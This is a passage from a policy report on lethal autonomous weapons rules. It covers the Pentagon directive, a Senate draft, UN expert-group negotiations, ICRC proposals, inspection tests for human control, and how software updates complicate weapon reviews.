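- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks, and target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again only against objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, as some electronic attacks do.

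The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably fall under the second exemption, which depends on the weapon's intended targets. In 2003, Patriot batteries were meant to target missiles but shot down two friendly aircraft. The first exemption is better defined because it does not cover a drone that normally waits for approval but can be set to act without it. Such a drone has an autonomous mode and must go through the review.

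In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. According to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua account of a Washington Post report, the government had not published an update by late September. The 2023 text was therefore still the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees of any waiver and, within 30 days, of any change to the directive. It must also report to them every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

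The update comes as the Pentagon tries to buy such weapons faster. It plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 to unite its drone programmes (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the Senate committee would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants more of these rules in law, where a memorandum could not change them. Its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on 10 June 2026, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but lists what a system needs for such judgment. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene or terminate its action. The system must give them adequate monitoring data, have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control,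 and record the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The records would be the most useful addition. Israeli officers and the Israeli army disagree about how carefully analysts checked Lavender's results, and nobody outside the Pentagon knows what the approving officers saw before the strike on the school in Minab. Good records would help settle both questions. "Logic" may be hard to supply for software that learned from examples, but engineers could at least store the picture, the score, the software version and the time each person spent on the decision.

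The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help estimate how often a weapon proposes a wrongful attack, which is the main unknown in judging whether a supervisor reduces harm. Near misses matter most here because they are more frequent than accidents.

The benefit of manual control is less certain. It suits a drone that circles for an hour, but it offers little in the last seconds of a missile's flight, or to a crew that has not practised. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, while the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, with a categorical exception for decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft binds the Pentagon only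 if Congress enacts it.

### What the UN expert group agreed

The measures on targets, time and area proposed by the UN group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, date back to its 2023 report. According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, states should limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and should train its operators. The group's December 2025 draft listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements.

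On 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its new report, its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, went through the latest draft with delegates. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that meeting, records him saying that one paragraph on the human role essentially followed the 2023 language, with clarifications to make it workable. The limits on targets and operations had therefore probably survived until then.

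The chair also said that the draft now required only that people *can* understand how a weapon will behave, rather than that they do, because understanding is hard to guarantee. What Gaver calls a hidden affordance would satisfy this rule, such as information in a manual that no commander has opened.

A week later, the chair presented the adopted report in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, listing a requirement for control and human judgment, measures for exercising them, and steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. States also agreed on measures for responsibility and accountability.

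Governments still disagreed widely about intervention and deactivation. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* describes an earlier consultation at which the chair asked whether the law always requires control while a weapon selects and attacks, or whether people can sometimes exercise it beforehand. The United Nations transcript records Türkiye's answer on the final day. Türkiye understood the report as not requiring constant direct control in every phase of use, and as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person authorised earlier. A state that reads the report this way could field a weapon that nobody can stop, as long as someone had set its limits before launch.

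That same day, the chair put on record that the report's characterisation of these weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function. So a manufacturer can't exclude a drone from the discussion by shipping it in approval mode if the crew can switch approval off.

Other safeguards were deleted on the last day. American and Russian diplomats, each side with about ten lawyers, pressed for the deletions in a closed session, according to 谭. The deleted passages required weapons to work predictably and reliably, users to consider ethics, and humans to review AI-identified targets before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also singles out the loss of human review. The Washington Post relied on three unnamed people and some documents, but Austria complained publicly a week later that a few delegations had made fundamental changes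 at the last minute.

The passage on human review came closest to specifying an affordance, since nobody can review a target without seeing the evidence for it and having a way to refuse. Several of the deletions also resemble rules in the Pentagon's own directive. The American government thus opposed in international talks some of what it already demands of its own suppliers, presumably to keep the freedom to change those rules.

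The chair had earlier removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. Some delegations objected to its treaty-like "shall", and changing it to "should" might have weakened existing duties. The deletion matters to designers because rules that cover only the use of a weapon affect them indirectly, through what armed forces are willing to buy.

### What the November conference decided

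The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts had met. A clear majority of states at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that little of the proposal was left by the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. At about two o'clock, the text still included negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both halves of the phrase. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

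States decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the expert group will keep drafting until 2028. They did not decide what the instrument will contain. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that they left it to the group to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Because the group works by consensus, any member can block that recommendation.

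### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC considers the experts' work a sufficient basis for a treaty but wants two additions that would constrain a weapon's software. In its August 2026 paper to the group, it proposed banning the development and use of weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It is also concerned about use outside the battlefield, since police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

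The other addition would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude civilian vehicles that are lawful targets only while soldiers are using them. An earlier draft of the UN text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 version did not.

Both rules would limit the target profile, which engineers define and inspectors can examine, so they would be easier to enforce than a requirement for "appropriate" judgment. But neither would protect families living below a radar on an apartment roof. Since 2021 the organisation has therefore also asked for limits on where, for how long and on what scale armed forces use these weapons, and for designs that allow effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation.

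### How an inspector could test the rules

Few of these requirements come with a test. The table suggests one for each, using an unarmed weapon on a test range.

| Requirement | Where it appears | What it protects | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable interface with feedback on status | Directive | The operator's view of the weapon's state and plan | Blank the screen at random moments, ask operators what the weapon will do next, and compare their answers with its log |
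| Means to intervene, terminate or deactivate | Directive, Senate draft | Veto and abort | Send stop commands at every stage of an attack and over a weak link, and note the last moment at which they work |
| Limits on time and area | Directive, UN drafts | The commander's ability to set limits | Put decoys just outside the boundary, and reveal others just after time runs out |
| End the engagement or seek input if it departs from intentions | Directive | The default and the lost-link behaviour | Jam the uplink, the downlink and then both, before and after the weapon selects a target |
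| Limit on the number of engagements | UN draft of December 2025 | A cap on the damage before anyone intervenes | Offer more decoys than the limit allows |
| Adequate monitoring data | Senate draft | The operator's view of the sensor evidence | Plant wrong labels and count how many operators catch using only the console |
| Fail-safe manual control | Senate draft | A person's ability to take over | Trigger a fault without warning and time how long an ordinary crew takes to regain control |
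| Records of target selection | Senate draft | Tracing an attack back to a responsible person | Ask outsiders to reconstruct an attack from the records alone |
| Effects that people can understand | UN report | The commander's knowledge before launch | Have commanders predict what the weapon will attack in new settings, then run the trial |
| Only military objectives by nature | ICRC | A narrow target profile | Mix military vehicles with buses and trucks of similar size and heat |
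| No targeting of people | ICRC | A target profile without people | Have people stand, crouch, crawl and raise their arms in front of the sensors |

One successful test of a stop command is weak evidence that it is reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that the command fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 successes in a row. A test with the manufacturer's own engineers at the console measures the best performance the design allows, and an ordinary crew at the end of a long shift may do far worse.

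The table omits "appropriate levels of human judgment" because an inspector can't measure it. A buyer could replace the phrase with a number, such as the minimum time an officer must have for each target when the largest expected group of targets appears at once. Kayser and Pletsch note that a crew beside the weapon can see changes around it. An inspector could also measure how long a remote crew takes to notice those changes.

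### Weapon reviews and software updates

Most states are parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires them to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so reviewers can demand changes before the design is final. According to a notice for a SIPRI briefing, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), officials both specify how people and machines will interact and carry out the legal reviews during procurement. If they do the two jobs separately, the lawyers may find out about a missing abort function after the state has signed the contract.

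Article 36 has weaknesses as a safeguard. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Türkiye insisted in September that the report's paragraph on reviews does not go beyond each state's existing obligations.

It may also be unclear what to review. Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that a sensor or computer that *may* supply data to an autonomous weapon could need review as part of that weapon, because the UN characterisation depends on capability. For a network such as Britain's Digital Targeting Web, that might mean reviewing hundreds of components.

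Software makes the problem harder because an update can change an approved weapon's effects. Suppose the first version of a drone's software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of trucks for launchers. An update raises these rates to 95% and 3%. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and trucks, accuracy rises from 94.5% to 96%, so the manufacturer can honestly advertise the update as an improvement.

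In the farming district, however, there are 49 trucks for each launcher. The first version selects an average of 0.9 launchers and 0.49 trucks, so 35% of its selections are wrong. The updated version selects 0.95 launchers and 1.47 trucks, so 61% are wrong. A reviewer who accepted the first version could well reject the second, even though the airframe, warhead and console have not changed.

An update can also change the control architecture. Changing one line of code might shorten a countdown from thirty seconds to five, or make a system that loses its link continue instead of return. Directive 3000.09 requires retesting after changes to a system's operating state, including changes that result from machine learning. This requirement is sensible but hard to reconcile with automatic updates like Scaleout's.

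A full legal review of every update would be too slow for a war in which camouflage changes weekly. Reviewers could approve a weapon together with a fixed set of tests, then accept minor updates that pass them. A change to the types of target, the default, the decision window or the lost-link behaviour would need a new review. The tests would have to include realistic proportions of trucks and launchers, because the worse version would have passed the balanced test above.

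### Binding or non-binding rules

ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Russia, the United States and others argue that existing law is enough. At the September meeting to prepare for the review conference, Russia argued that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons and that the weapons could reduce the harm that law exists to prevent. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form. Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty, and does not want the UN report to restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

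The argument for leaving the form of control to states has some merit, because a ship's gun and a drone over farmland need different controls. National policy can also be more specific. Directive 3000.09, for example, covers interfaces in more detail than anything agreed in the UN talks. But these points support rules that vary with the target and surroundings, not an absence of rules. The existing law that Russia relies on requires commanders to spare civilians but does not specify what engineers must enable them to see.

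Austria argued the opposite at the same meeting. It said that states will adopt many national interpretations that undermine the law if there are no common rules, and that another round of discussion without a clear aim will settle nothing. The American memorandum of June 2026 lends this some support, because a president could order a rewrite of the Pentagon's safeguards in 90 days, while withdrawing from a treaty is slower and more public.

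Türkiye's concern about source code can be met, because every test in the table needs a weapon, a console and a test range, but not the code. A more serious difficulty is that no state will let a rival run these tests on its latest weapon, and the software may change within weeks of an inspection. A treaty would therefore have to depend largely on states inspecting their own weapons, as Article 36 does. It might be easier to enforce for features that a software update can't change, such as the lack of a receiver.

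*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 governments in favour of a treaty midway through the November conference. They could write one without Russia and the United States, as other states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. The mine treaty changed what many armies buy, but neither Russia nor the United States joined it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it since late 2025 because they fear a Russian attack. An autonomous weapons treaty would face the same pressure, especially from states that expect an enemy to jam their drones.
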